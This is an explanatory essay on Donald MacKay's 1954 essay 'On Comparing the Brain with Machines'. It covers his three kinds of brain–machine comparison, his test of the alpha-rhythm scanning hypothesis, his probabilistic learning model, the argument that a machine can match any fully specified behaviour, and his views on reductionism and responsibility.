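# Donald M. MacKay's "On Comparing the Brain with Machines" (1954)

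## What is the essay, and what dispute did it enter?

"On Comparing the Brain with Machines" is an essay by the British physicist Donald M. MacKay on what we can learn from comparing the human brain with a machine. MacKay first gave it as a talk in September 1953 and published it in 1954. In nine pages and without equations, he separates three comparisons that are easily confused and defends one of them as a method of brain research. He ends by arguing that a complete physical account of the brain would not do away with decision or responsibility.

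MacKay gave the talk on 8 September at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, held that year in Liverpool. A bibliography of his work on the American Scientific Affiliation's site lists it as part of a symposium on "Cybernetics". He spoke to three of the association's sections at once: J (psychology), A (mathematics and physics) and I (physiology). His audience therefore included people who studied behaviour, people who studied nerves and people who knew electronics, and he could not assume that any of them knew the others' technical terms.

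Three printings followed. In *Donald MacKay*, his own publication list from the 1960s, MacKay gives the first as no. 40 of *The Advancement of Science*, the association's journal, dated March 1954. *American Scientist* published the essay in volume 42 in April 1954, and the Smithsonian Institution (1954) reprinted that version in its annual report. The American printings have "artifact" where MacKay had earlier written "artefact", his word for an artificial mechanism designed to behave like a living thing.

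### MacKay before 1953

MacKay (1922–1987) came to brain research from electronics. According to DeLashmutt's short biography, *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*, he grew up in the far north of Scotland, took a physics degree at St Andrews in 1943 and spent three years working on radar for the Admiralty. He lectured in physics at King's College London from 1946 to 1960, then moved to Keele, where he helped set up a department of communication and neuroscience.

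MacKay's doctorate was on high-speed analogue computers, and he used the distinction between analogue and digital machines in much of his writing about the brain. A digital machine represents a quantity by discrete states, such as a row of switches that are each on or off. An analogue machine represents it by a continuously variable physical quantity, usually a voltage. For example, an engineer who wants to know how a weight on a spring will move can build a circuit whose voltage obeys the same differential equation and watch how the voltage changes.

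In May 1949 MacKay privately circulated a paper on combining the two techniques. In *Introductory Note to The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link*, he later recalled arguing that purely digital encoding could not permit the most general possible transformation of information. He had suggested adding logic elements with variable thresholds, which are switches whose readiness to switch can be adjusted. So four years before Liverpool, he already had engineering doubts about the on-off machine as a general model for handling information.

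That September MacKay joined the Ratio Club, a London dining club for scientists that met in a basement at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases. According to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*, the neurologist John Bates founded it for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and barred professors so that nobody would defer to anybody. In his first list of candidates, Bates put MacKay only under "computing machines". MacKay was the youngest of the twenty-one members, who also included the mathematician Alan Turing, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the brain-wave researcher W. Grey Walter.

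Warren McCulloch, an American neuropsychiatrist, was the speaker at the club's opening meeting. He and MacKay became close friends, although MacKay was a strict Calvinist and McCulloch was not. In 1951 MacKay went to the United States as a Rockefeller Fellow and worked in McCulloch's basement laboratory in Chicago. At the start of the essay, MacKay dismisses a view of the brain that he had argued over at length with McCulloch, its best-known defender.

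### Cybernetics, feedback and nerve nets

"Wiener's book" was *Cybernetics* (1948), by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Its subtitle, *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, also defines the field. The central idea is feedback. A system with feedback returns some measure of its results to its input, so that the difference between the actual and intended results drives its next action. A thermostat works this way, and so does a person reaching for a cup, who sees how far the hand still has to go.

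A description like that one refers to signals being received, stored, compared and acted on, but doesn't specify what the system is made of, so it would fit nerves or radio valves equally well. MacKay calls this the language of information and control. It appealed to him because both physiologists, who observe the brain from outside, and psychologists, who study what people do and report, could use it.

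Nerve-net theory was more specific. In 1943 McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts replaced the living nerve cell with an idealised one that either fires or does not fire at each tick of a clock. It fires when enough of the cells feeding it have just fired. A cell with two inputs performs the logical "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if it needs only one, so networks of these cells can carry out logical operations. McCulloch and Pitts also argued that such nets, suitably equipped, could match a Turing machine, the abstract device of fixed rules and written symbols that Turing had used to define step-by-step computation in 1936. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, quote McCulloch's summary from 1948 that the two men had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine".

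### McCulloch's computer and Jefferson's sonnet

*Time*'s *The Thinking Machine*, an article from early 1950, reported that Wiener thought the human brain resembled a computing machine, and that McCulloch went further and said the brain actually is a computer, "very like computers built by men". On this account, the brain's roughly ten billion nerve cells are living electrical relays, and their pulses make up thoughts and decisions. *Time* added that some practical computer engineers deplored the analogy. According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the popular media went on calling computers "electronic brains" or "giant brains" for years.

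In *The Brain Computing Machine*, an article for electrical engineers, McCulloch (1949) also extended the comparison to medicine, explaining disorders of the brain as damage to the structure or as relays running at the wrong voltage. Without naming anyone, MacKay told his Liverpool audience that naively likening mental disorder to the ills of digital computers was a pastime which had "justifiably irritated those more painfully close to the problem".

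MacKay recalled that in 1951 people defended the digital picture of the brain by arguing that a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, had to use digital encoding to transmit information with maximum efficiency. He took the argument seriously enough to test it. Information is measured here in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. If a nerve fibre either carries a pulse or stays silent at each tick of a clock, it can convey at most one bit per tick. Suppose instead that the length of the gap between pulses carries the message. If the receiving cell can tell sixteen equally likely gap lengths apart, each gap conveys four bits, because four yes-or-no choices pick out one of sixteen. Which scheme conveys information faster depends on how long the gaps must be and how finely a real synapse can time them.

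McCulloch tracked down the physiological figures and MacKay did the calculation for their joint paper, published in 1952. MacKay had insisted on including McCulloch's name because he thought the digital modellers would accept the point more readily with McCulloch's endorsement. Husbands and Holland report that the two men found no support for binary coding on grounds of efficiency, and that coding by intervals would do better under conditions that seemed to match those of the nervous system. This removed one reason for thinking the brain digital, but it did not show what code the brain uses, and neither man claimed it did.

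The best-known person on the other side in Britain was Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, where engineers had recently built one of the first stored-program computers. On 9 June 1949 he gave a public lecture, *The mind of mechanical man*, which the *British Medical Journal* printed (Jefferson, 1949). In its best-remembered sentence, which the technical publisher O'Reilly and others still reproduce, Jefferson refused to equate machine and brain until a machine had written a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by shuffling symbols at random, and knew that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though it might easily be made to signal such feelings.

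Jefferson's demand sets two conditions. The machine must write a sonnet, which anyone can check, and it must do so because of emotions it felt. Jefferson had already said that outward signals of feeling would not satisfy him, so it is hard to see what a machine could do to meet the second condition. His objection also went beyond the computers of 1949. According to the minutes of a discussion at Manchester, reproduced in the University of Auckland's *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, he was willing to call the respiratory system mechanical, but not the mind.

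Turing, who also worked at Manchester, responded the following year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that nobody could settle whether machines can think by looking up how people ordinarily use the words, so he replaced the question with an imitation game.

Many biologists stood between McCulloch and Jefferson. In the Smithsonian Institution's volume, the article after MacKay's is by George W. Corner, an American embryologist who willingly treated a muscle, or a hunting dog, as a mechanism. Corner granted that something much like feedback wiring can be seen in the brain, but he reported a feeling among conservative anatomists and physiologists that cybernetic ideas "fall far short of explaining the workings of the nervous system". He partly blamed his own profession, which had not yet given the engineers a complete description of the animal to imitate. He said he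 did not know whether Shakespeare writing a sonnet was also a purely material process. The sonnet had evidently become the stock example, and MacKay uses it too.

### Three questions in place of one

MacKay had declined to join this quarrel on its own terms well before Liverpool. On 13 November 1950 he read a paper, *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, to the Philosophy of Science Group, a British society of scientists and philosophers. He began the abstract by saying that the paper was "not concerned with analogies between contemporary computing machines and brains", nor with much of what was called cybernetics. He wanted to ask how far an artificial organism could in principle parallel human activity, especially the kinds from which people infer that others have minds. He added that he was not proposing the artefact as a detailed model of the human brain.

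By 1953 his interest had moved. He now opened by insisting that someone who compares the brain with machines may have any of three quite different questions in mind:

1. How far does the brain resemble existing mechanisms, such as electronic computing machines?
2. How far could a suitably designed artefact imitate human behaviour?
3. How far can we envisage a model that would imitate human behaviour and also work internally on the same principles as the brain?

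In 1950 MacKay had pursued the question about imitation and expressly left aside the question about internal principles. At Liverpool he gives imitation a few paragraphs, saying that an artefact could in principle meet any test of behaviour that someone can specify exactly, or even statistically. Most of the essay is about internal principles, because he thinks that question has the greatest practical importance. He wants a model that brain researchers can use.

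MacKay dismisses the remaining comparison, between the brain and existing machines, in four sentences, although it was the one that excited the newspapers. He says that electronic computers are not designed to resemble the brain, and that their designers in fact set out to make them unlike it in most of the functions that matter. He adds that a machine with tastes in art and "occasional ideas of its own" would have limited, or at least unusual, uses. He considers any remaining resemblances trivial for his present purpose.

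This argument is perhaps too quick. A designer's intentions do not settle what the product turns out to be like, and the history is less tidy than MacKay makes it sound. John von Neumann, whose 1945 draft for the EDVAC computer shaped most later machines, described its circuits in terms borrowed from McCulloch and Pitts's idealised nerve cells. McCulloch's claim was also about parts, that relays and nerve cells are both either on or off, while MacKay answers with functions, such as having tastes and having ideas. Both men could be right, because two machines can share their components and do entirely different things.

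Turing had a better reply available. At the Manchester discussion he stressed that a universal machine can turn itself into any other machine, so what a computer does depends on its program as much as on its designer. The payroll machine of 1953 had no aesthetic preferences, but perhaps a differently programmed one could behave as though it did. MacKay could have accepted this, because it concerns what a machine could be made to do. That is his question about imitation, on which he concedes nearly everything.

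The qualification "for our present purpose" is also important. MacKay wants to find out how the brain works, and a physiologist learns little from a likeness between the brain and a machine built for arithmetic unless it suggests something to look for in the tissue. Someone could still propose the digital computer as a hypothesis about the brain's working principles and test it against the brain. MacKay allows for this later in the essay, where he includes "the digital-computer model" among the candidates that the evidence has not yet ruled out. He expects it to be abandoned as other models appear "which beg fewer questions".

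## How should a model of the brain be built and tested?

MacKay starts building his research model from an advantage he thinks only the study of the brain has. Physiologists and psychologists can both supply evidence, but they report it in different vocabularies. "Forty pulses a second in this nerve" and "she recognised the triangle" may describe the same event, though it is hard to translate one into the other.

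In the language of information and control, the pulses are a signal of a certain capacity, and recognising a triangle means giving the same response to many different inputs. A designer can then ask what sort of mechanism would produce that response from those signals.

In the Smithsonian Institution's reprint, MacKay describes building and testing a model as a cycle. The designer first collects what is known about how the brain handles information, at every level from the nerve cell to the whole person. MacKay warns that this knowledge gives less guidance than one might think. It mostly rules mechanisms out, such as any that need faster signals than nerves can carry. The designer then chooses a mechanism that could handle information as the brain does. Many candidates fit the evidence, so the choice is "much more a matter of intuitive judgment than of strict deduction".

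The designer first works out in detail how the chosen mechanism would behave and how it would go wrong, then goes back to the brain to look for the same fault. If the brain doesn't have it, the mismatch may suggest what to change in the model, and the next round begins. MacKay qualifies this with "if we are lucky", and his own example shows why.

### Trying to trick the visual system

People recognise a square whether it is near and large or distant and small, and in 1953 nobody knew how. MacKay mentions a hypothesis, without naming its originators, that the visual cortex rhythmically enlarges and shrinks its image about ten times a second. It came from the founders of nerve-net theory. Pitts and McCulloch (1947), in *How we know universals; the perception of auditory and visual forms*, looked for a network that would give the same output for every version of a shape. Their solution was to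 produce all the versions, measure something about each one and take the average:

a = (1/N) Σ f(Tφ)

Here φ is the pattern of excitation that reaches the cortex, T stands for each of N changes of size in turn, and f is whatever the network measures. Suppose, for illustration, that the measurement is 3 for a small square, 5 for a medium one and 10 for a large one. Whichever square the eye receives, the cortex produces all three, so the average is always 6. A triangle would give three other numbers and, ideally, a different average.

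A brain could do this with separate measuring cells for every size, but Pitts and McCulloch thought this would usually take too many cells. They proposed a single set of measuring cells that receives the different sizes one after another, which takes longer but needs fewer cells. They suggested that the timing came from the alpha rhythm, the electrical rhythm of about ten cycles a second at the back of the head. They took it to be a sheet of activity sweeping up and down through the layers of the cortex, so that each layer in turn passed on its own version of the image.

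The idea had support in MacKay's circle. *Forgotten rhythms* (Quigley, 2021) reports that a 1949 paper by Grey Walter, of the Ratio Club, and a co-author also treated alpha as a scanning rhythm. In their account, the rhythm recoded what the eye received into a ten-per-second time base before it reached other parts of the cortex.

MacKay asked how someone could trick such a mechanism, and whether the same trick would work on a person. He proposed showing it a figure whose size fluctuates at the same rate as the internal magnifier. In the illustration above, suppose the square on the screen shrinks exactly as the cortex magnifies it. The two changes cancel, so the measuring cells receive a medium square throughout, and the average is 5 instead of 6. The person should then fail to recognise the square, or at least see something odd.

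MacKay tested this with a television tube that drew a square or a triangle whose size rose and fell at the same rate as the electrical potential on the subject's scalp. In several such tests he found no sign of abnormal perception. The essay does not give the number of subjects, and for details MacKay refers to a four-page paper he published in 1953.

Walter used a person's own brain waves to trigger flashes of light. In a passage that Quigley quotes, he reported that the first exposure to this flicker set off brief discharges like those of epilepsy in more than half of young normal adults. By contrast, MacKay's subjects apparently noticed no effect when the brain's rhythm was fed back as a change of size.

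MacKay concluded from this result only that the model was "wrong in at least one respect", not that scanning never occurs. The result counts against the simplest scanner, in which a change of size on the screen combines directly with the change inside the head. A more elaborate scanner might correct for regular changes in its input. Timing also matters, because the two changes cancel only when one shrinks the image as the other enlarges it, and signals take time to travel from the eye to the cortex.

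The figure in MacKay's experiment followed the brain waves, but it may also have imposed its own rhythm on them. The American patent *Pattern photic stimulator* (1958) covers a similar device for medical use, with a circle on a cathode-ray tube that can expand in step with the viewer's brain waves. When the circle instead expanded at a fixed rate of five times a second, the viewer's brain waves developed a clear component at five cycles a second.

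By MacKay's own standard, the test was only half a success, because it exposed a failure but gave little indication of which part of the model to change. He says that the scanning model did not meet the anatomical tests very well either, and that he had other reasons for doubting it, which he does not go into. One difficulty was already well known. Hans Berger, who discovered the alpha rhythm in 1924, found that it typically weakened when people looked at something or paid attention, as Jensen and Bonnefond (2026) recount in *The alpha rhythm*. A scanner used to recognise shapes would be expected to stay active when there was a shape to recognise.

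Neuroscientists still disagree about what the alpha rhythm does for vision, though they no longer argue about magnification. Jensen and Bonnefond favour an account in which pulses of inhibition interrupt the firing of nerve cells about every tenth of a second, and a strong rhythm reduces activity in regions the task does not need. If this is right, whether a person sees a faint flash should depend partly on when in the cycle it arrives.

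Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, tested this on six people, with 6,020 trials each. On every trial a patch of visual noise appeared for 8 milliseconds, and half of the patches contained a faint striped target. At the favourable points in the alpha cycle, people reported more of the real targets and fewer that weren't there, so they were not just more willing to say yes. The effect was modest. Sensitivity, measured as d′, averaged 1.54 and differed by about 0.21 between the best and worst points in the cycle. Only three of the six people showed a significant effect individually, and Pilipenko and colleagues list many earlier studies that failed to replicate effects of this kind.

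The stronger claim that vision takes separate samples at the alpha rate is less well supported. If it were true, the speed of a person's alpha rhythm should correlate with the size of certain illusions about where moving objects are. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion‐Position Illusions* (2025) reports no such correlation, though the study could have missed a very small one.

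Experimenters can try to settle the matter by manipulating the rhythm, but *Rhythmic stimulation elicits multiple, concurrent neural responses* (2026) points out that rhythmic stimulation can also affect vision directly, for instance through changes in brightness. MacKay would have faced the same problem if his subjects had seen something odd, because a growing and shrinking square on a television tube might do this too.

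### Guns with uncertain triggers

MacKay's own proposal starts from the easily overlooked restriction that the brain it describes must be one that could have grown, whereas an engineer can wire a computer from a complete diagram. Pitts and McCulloch had remarked that genes can fix only a statistical order, and that "original chaos must reign over nets that learn". MacKay and others were therefore studying networks that organise themselves, which they called statistical models.

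MacKay distinguishes two senses in which a model of the brain can be "statistical". In the kind of model he credits to W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952), every element behaves deterministically and only the wiring is more or less random. In the kind MacKay had proposed himself, the elements are uncertain, to a degree that something in the system can control. An Ashby network returned to the same state and given the same input must respond as it did before, whereas a MacKay network may respond differently. MacKay thought the most promising model would be statistical in both senses.

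MacKay compares a typical element to a gun with an unreliable trigger. The farther the trigger moves, the more likely the gun is to fire, but no position short of the end guarantees it. When one gun fires, it changes the tension in another gun's trigger without necessarily firing it. Each link in the network thus has an adjustable probability of working, which generally depends on where and when neighbouring elements are active. Ordinary electrical noise in the trigger would be enough to produce this randomness, so the model doesn't require a mysterious kind of chance.

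The network also receives signals of success and failure, and it learns by using them to change these probabilities. MacKay gives no formula, but as an illustration, suppose that a response has a probability of 0.5 and that each success raises that probability by a fifth of its distance from 1. The first success raises it to 0.6, the second to 0.68 and the third to 0.744. After ten successes it is about 0.95. It never reaches 1, so there is always some chance that the network will try something different. If each failure cuts the probability by a fifth, a habit that has stopped working weakens gradually. For example, a single failure after the third success brings the probability back to about 0.6.

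In MacKay's scheme, the network learns to match its input. When an input pattern keeps recurring, the network tries out various patterns of internal activity, and the success signals strengthen the ones that fit. MacKay calls a fitting pattern a "matching response". On this view, recognising a triangle means producing the response that matches triangles.

The network could also have a higher level that adjusts how likely each response at a lower level is. Suppose the lower level responds to individual shapes. In a room full of road signs, the higher level might favour the triangle response before any triangle has appeared. It would then be responding to something that many situations have in common, and MacKay thought that enough such levels could produce "abstractions of any order". The suggestion is attractive, but he does not show that these levels would form by themselves.

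The essay summarizes work MacKay had done elsewhere. For the probabilistic model, he refers to his contribution to the 1951 Macy conference on cybernetics and to a 1952 symposium on whether machines can have minds. The elements with variable thresholds in his 1949 memorandum look like an early version of the uncertain trigger. He later printed that memorandum as an appendix to *Operational Aspects of Intellect*, a paper he gave in 1958.

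MacKay told his Liverpool audience that he wished he could go into more detail, and one important detail he left out is how the success signal strengthens the right links. If a thousand guns have fired before a success, most of them probably had nothing to do with it. Repetition helps, because irrelevant links will be active before failures about as often as before successes, but in a large network this could take a very long time. Computer scientists later named this the credit-assignment problem. MacKay doesn't address it when he describes the network groping its way "more and more quickly" towards a match.

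### What makes a model useful

MacKay compares a research model to an adjustable template. The researcher holds it against the brain and sets aside whatever it fits, which makes what nobody yet understands easier to see. For this purpose, MacKay cares less about how well a model predicts than about how clearly its failures show what to change.

MacKay's example comes from astronomy. Before Kepler, astronomers described the planets as moving on epicycles, which are circles whose centres move on other circles. When an observation didn't fit, they could add another circle. Kepler's ellipses can't be adjusted in this way, so the older scheme could have accommodated the anomalous motion of Mercury more easily than Kepler's theory. MacKay still prefers Kepler's theory, because we learn very little from a theory that needs a new hypothesis for each new phenomenon.

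The history of Mercury's orbit supports MacKay up to a point. After astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, the orbit still turned by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than their theory predicted, and in 1915 Einstein explained the excess with general relativity. The failed prediction was very informative, but astronomers could detect so small a discrepancy only because their theory gave exact numbers. MacKay expected little from equations and was proposing to do largely without numbers, which makes the example awkward for him.

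MacKay also asks that a model go wrong in the same ways as the brain, which is a stricter demand than matching its success rate. Suppose people misread 10 shapes out of 100 and a model also misreads 10. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they will overlap by only one shape on average. A model that misread eight of the same ten would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism, though not conclusive, because some shapes may be so ambiguous that almost any mechanism would misread them. The most useful faults are therefore the strange ones that only a particular design would produce, and the scanning test was a search for such a fault.

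MacKay expects mathematicians to object that nothing counts as a theory until it produces equations. The objection reflects a serious worry that a model without numerical predictions can be hard to refute, because its defenders can usually find a way to call the result a success. MacKay replies that even a gigantic equation relating all the brain's variables would be little help, since nobody would ever measure most of them. The data he wants to explain are mostly qualitative, such as whether a person recognises a shape. For him, understanding the brain means knowing what to expect and what to infer "when the expected doesn't happen".

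This is a good defence of the method but a weaker one of the probabilistic model. The scanning hypothesis made a prediction that involved measuring only the frequency of the alpha rhythm, and MacKay could still test it in a laboratory and find that it failed. He recommends the probabilistic model as general enough to be "capable of any activity we may care to specify", which means that no behaviour could count against it. Evidence against it would have to come from inside the brain, but he says only that the model bears "promising resemblances" to the nervous and hormonal systems, without listing them. Pitts and McCulloch had named the layers of cortex in which their scanner was supposed to work. At least as MacKay presents the two hypotheses in the essay, the one he rejected met his own criteria better than the one he preferred.

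MacKay might have accepted this. He calls model-making rudimentary, and says that if his model survives another twenty years without changing almost beyond recognition, it will have been "of small service".

The practical purpose of building such a model was to help with mental illness. MacKay thought psychiatrists and physiologists found it hard to cooperate because neither could easily imagine what the other's terms corresponded to in their own field. A diagram of how information flows through a successful model might include features that both could recognise. In a footnote, he gave the example of certain hallucinations. In the probabilistic model, signals from the senses normally correct the internal matching response. If those signals are diverted, the response continues uncorrected, and the person may perceive something that isn't there. MacKay thought some hallucinations suggested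 that the correcting signals had been diverted rather than simply being absent. A physiologist could at least begin to look for that difference.

The search for a specific neural process behind the visual disturbances of schizophrenia has been long, and the introduction to *Slowed alpha oscillations and percept formation in psychotic psychopathology* (2023) acknowledges that theories of disturbed perception had still not identified one. The paper considers whether the pace of the alpha rhythm affects how people with psychosis form perceptions.

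## What can a machine that behaves like a person show about minds?

MacKay's research model had to work like the brain internally. He thought it was much easier to say whether a machine could match a person's outward behaviour, such as writing sonnets or framing novel hypotheses. He said that in principle it could, as long as someone can specify the behaviour.

### Turning a test into a machine

In the Smithsonian Institution's reprint, MacKay argues that if a tester states what behaviour to expect in given circumstances, a "simple logical process" can turn that statement into a description of at least one mechanism that behaves in this way. Engineers could in principle build the mechanism from kinds of parts that already existed in 1953. It might be "inordinately bulky", but nobody could tell its performance from the behaviour the tester described. MacKay concludes that people who say "You'll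 never get a machine to do such-and-such" are bound to lose the argument once they say precisely what would satisfy them.

MacKay doesn't describe the logical process, but a lookup table is enough. Suppose a test has three yes/no inputs, such as whether a light is on, whether a bell is ringing and whether food is present. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so a table with one row for each can list the right responses, and a few relays can look them up. People also respond to what happened earlier, so a more realistic table needs a row for each possible history. Twenty yes/no inputs in succession have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories. If the test is statistical, each row also needs a random choice. For example, if people in some situation laugh seven times out of ten, the machine draws a random number from 1 to 10 and laughs if it is 7 or less.

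The table becomes enormous if it has to cover conversation. A typed question of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, could take about 10¹⁴³ forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. MacKay's "in principle" therefore covers machines that nobody could build. Mays had already objected to this kind of reasoning in *Can Machines Think?*, a reply to Turing. Citing Kant, he argued that a thing can be logically possible without being able to exist.

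The argument works for any finite test, but it fails for some tasks with infinitely many cases. One such task is to "say whether this computer program will eventually stop or run for ever". The instruction is exact, since every program does one or the other, but Turing's work of 1936 implies that no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer for every program. A table of right answers exists for the first million programs, but the instruction doesn't include a method for filling it in. MacKay's argument works only if the tester states the responses themselves, not just a standard they must meet. "Frame a novel hypothesis that turns out to be true" only sets a standard. This doesn't show that people can do something machines can't, because nobody has shown that people can solve the problem about programs either.

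In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1953) gave a fuller version of the argument to the Victoria Institute, a London society that discussed science and Christian belief. The mathematician Martyn Cundy objected that it was self-evident, because once we decide what a machine is to do, we can imagine a machine that does it. We could even record a person's life and play it back, he said. MacKay replied that a recording can't hold a conversation, because it would answer a new question with the response to an old one. That works against recordings, but a table with a row for every possible question could hold the conversation and would be just as uninteresting. Cundy was nearly right that the argument is trivial, though it is still useful against someone who insists that machines have limits but won't say what they are.

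In the same paper, MacKay also imagined a printer with a vocabulary of 5,000 words that chooses each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the words before it. After "eaten my", for instance, it would favour words for food. Taking account of only the previous two words would require 5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000 = 125 billion probabilities, far too many to set by hand. MacKay suggested that the machine could learn them instead. A person could correct it as they would a child, or it could extract its own corrections from a large enough supply of English text.

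As of late 2026, language models (programs that learn to predict text) write sonnets on request, and AI systems have produced hypotheses and mathematical proofs that were new to specialists. These systems learned from examples, much as MacKay thought his printer could, and nobody built them from a full specification of human behaviour.

MacKay thought the hard part was specifying the test, and he doubted that anyone would ever be clever enough to devise an exhaustive one for humanlike behaviour, even in principle. He thought we could correct any fault in an artificial personality once we could say what it was, but we might not understand people well enough to list all the faults. For example, someone may notice that a remark "isn't like her" without being able to state the rule it breaks. In reply to a questioner at the Victoria Institute, MacKay added that analysing a personality changes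 it, perhaps unavoidably, as measurement does in atomic physics. He gave the old Scottish verdict of "not proven" on whether an artificial personality could ever be fully human.

A machine that learns from examples can pick up regularities that nobody has stated, so the lack of an exhaustive test needn't stop anyone from building it. But without such a test, nobody can show that it fully matches human behaviour.

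### What matching behaviour leaves open

The philosophers who argued with MacKay at the time were answering his earlier papers, and Mays stated their worry most clearly in his article on Turing. If a machine said "I feel toothache", Mays wrote, we wouldn't attach the same significance to it as if a person had said it. We might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. He also thought that how a machine reaches a result matters more than the result, since someone who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in a newspaper hasn't exercised judgment.

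The giant table illustrates Mays's point well. It could pass any finite test of conversation by looking up every reply, and few people would call that thinking. The American philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind in 1981 to argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence.

MacKay too granted that meeting every test we can put into words would not prove that an artefact has a mind in the full human sense. He said this at the end of his July 1952 paper for "Mentality in Machines", one of the symposia in the Aristotelian Society's *Men and machines*. Even so, Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, contrasts his "empirical optimism" with the more sceptical approach of the other speakers, J. O. Wisdom and R. J. Spilsbury.

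Gordon Barnes, who heard the Victoria Institute paper, objected that engineers could build a series of machines running from MacKay's artefact down to a thermostat, and that below the thermostat one could put a cork bobbing on water. He argued that either all of them have minds or someone must say where in the series minds begin. MacKay replied that we can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without knowing how many hairs make a beard. This answers the demand for a sharp boundary, but it helps less with deciding what to look for, because everyone agrees that beards consist of hair and there is no such agreement about minds.

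MacKay thought that people often asked this question badly, by ridiculing the idea that a mass of radio valves could fall in love. He argued that even in humans, it is the person who falls in love, not the mass of nerve cells.

### The advertising sign

The essay's postscript is about this distinction between persons and their parts. MacKay wrote it for people who see brain research as an attempt to "debunk man". They fear that if physical causes fully explain their actions, their decisions make no difference. MacKay thought that they and the people who want to debunk man make the same mistake, and he used the example of an electric advertising sign to explain it.

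An electrician can list every lamp and wire in an advertising sign, and someone could build a perfect replica from the list, although the list contains no mention of an advertisement. In that sense the sign is "nothing but" lamps and wires. MacKay calls it reductionism to go further and conclude that there isn't really an advertisement there. This confuses an exhaustive account, which leaves no part of the sign out, with an exclusive one, which rules out any other account. We find the advertisement when we "start all over again" and describe the same sign in a different, complementary language, not when we look for a gap between the lamps.

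A reductionist might appeal to Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more than we need. MacKay replies that the razor applies only to choices between descriptions in the same language. Suppose one electrician blames a flickering lamp on a loose wire, and another blames a loose wire and an undetectable second current. The razor is a reason to reject the second current, but it is no reason to prefer "forty lamps are lit" to "the sign says OPEN", because these aren't rival explanations.

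MacKay then applies this to the brain. "My decision" belongs to the language of the actor, the person deciding, while physiology belongs to the language of an observer. The decision is my description, from my standpoint, of the whole pattern of activity, including any random part. We should therefore not expect to find it as one more link in the physical chain, or in any gaps the chain may have. The sign is an imperfect analogy here because the electrician and the advertiser both look at it from outside, and the sign has no standpoint of its own.

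Two accounts can be compatible without both being true. A Roman augur could say that a naturalist's account of a flock of birds is exhaustive but not exclusive, and that the gods' message appears only in the language of omens. MacKay's argument doesn't refute the augur. We believe in the advertisement because we know that somebody wrote it and that other people can read it, and we need independent grounds for believing in decisions too.

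MacKay accepted this. When C. D. Curling asked at the Victoria Institute how to decide between complementary descriptions, MacKay agreed that Curling had found the real problem. Norman reports that in 1957 MacKay pointed out that even the tightest proof that two descriptions are complementary doesn't make either of them valid. His independent grounds for believing in decisions come from first-hand experience. If someone asks me whether an action was "of your will", I know directly what the question means and can answer it. That is better evidence than the augur has, though people can be wrong about why they acted.

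The philosopher Peter Alexander raised a different difficulty in 1956, which Norman recounts. He argued that if two descriptions cover exactly the same features, one should translate into the other and we need only one of them. If they cover different features, science leaves something out. MacKay replied with a geometrical comparison. A floor plan includes every point of a building, projected onto the ground, but omits the heights, which a drawing of the front would show. This comparison doesn't fit the sign, because the electrician's list is supposed to be enough to build a perfect replica, and nobody could rebuild a house from its floor plan alone.

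MacKay later set out conditions for calling two descriptions complementary. They must refer to the same thing, and it must be possible for each to be exhaustive in its own terms. They must also assert different things, because the concepts in each make sense only from a standpoint that excludes the other's. Under these conditions, two statements aren't complementary just because they don't conflict. The conditions don't settle what a decision does, however.

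In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) answers the objection that a decision makes no difference if the physical causes are sufficient. He argues that cause and effect is the wrong relation to look for between the two. When mathematicians draw a figure on a blackboard, the chalk embodies the geometry problem, and neither causes the other. You can't change the problem without changing the chalk, though the same problem could also appear in ink.

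Cundy had argued that we could not trust reasoning if it had mechanical causes. MacKay replied that an electrical account explains why a computer prints a certain conclusion, but we need mathematics or logic to judge whether the conclusion follows. This shows why we need both languages, but not that the mathematics affects what the computer prints. MacKay could have gone further by pointing out that different machines print 12 when someone multiplies 3 by 4, and that only the arithmetic explains what they have in common. In the same way, a decision to leave early might explain what a person does across many slightly different states of the brain. A critic could still say that all the causation happens at the physical level, and MacKay would agree.

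### Responsibility and the announced prediction

MacKay's 1951 paper on mind-like artefacts compared his machine's random choices with human free will. Pirenne (1952), in *Mind-Like Behaviour in Artefacts and the Concept of Mind*, objected that many people know from direct experience that free will and indeterminacy are different. Mays criticised the same passage. In his reply, which Norman quotes, MacKay said he now regretted his "three sentences on human choice" and considered unpredictability less important for responsibility than other criteria.

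MacKay goes further in the 1954 essay, saying that indeterminism in his brain is not his reason for holding himself responsible, and that the more physically reliable his brain is, the less excuse he has. For example, a driver has an excuse if a random event in a nerve jerks his arm and the car hits a cyclist, but not if his brain is working properly and he steers at the cyclist on purpose. At the Victoria Institute, MacKay had said that we should ask whether the act was the outcome of a decision, not whether it had a physical cause.

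The example shows that randomness isn't enough for responsibility. MacKay's opponents can agree that a random jerk isn't a responsible act and still hold that responsibility requires some indeterminacy, because they think a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise with exactly the same past. MacKay's distinction between two languages doesn't answer them, because their question about what a person could have done is already in the actor's language.

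MacKay does allow one kind of unpredictability. If you tell someone your prediction of what they will do, he says, you can't correct it for its own effect on them, because they will always be "one jump ahead" of your data. According to Norman, this was the first published hint of an argument that MacKay developed for the rest of his career. The argument grew out of discussions at the Ratio Club, where he had imagined a "cerebroscope" that displays a person's beliefs. If she watches the display and believes it, the display has to show that she believes that she believes that she believes, and so on.

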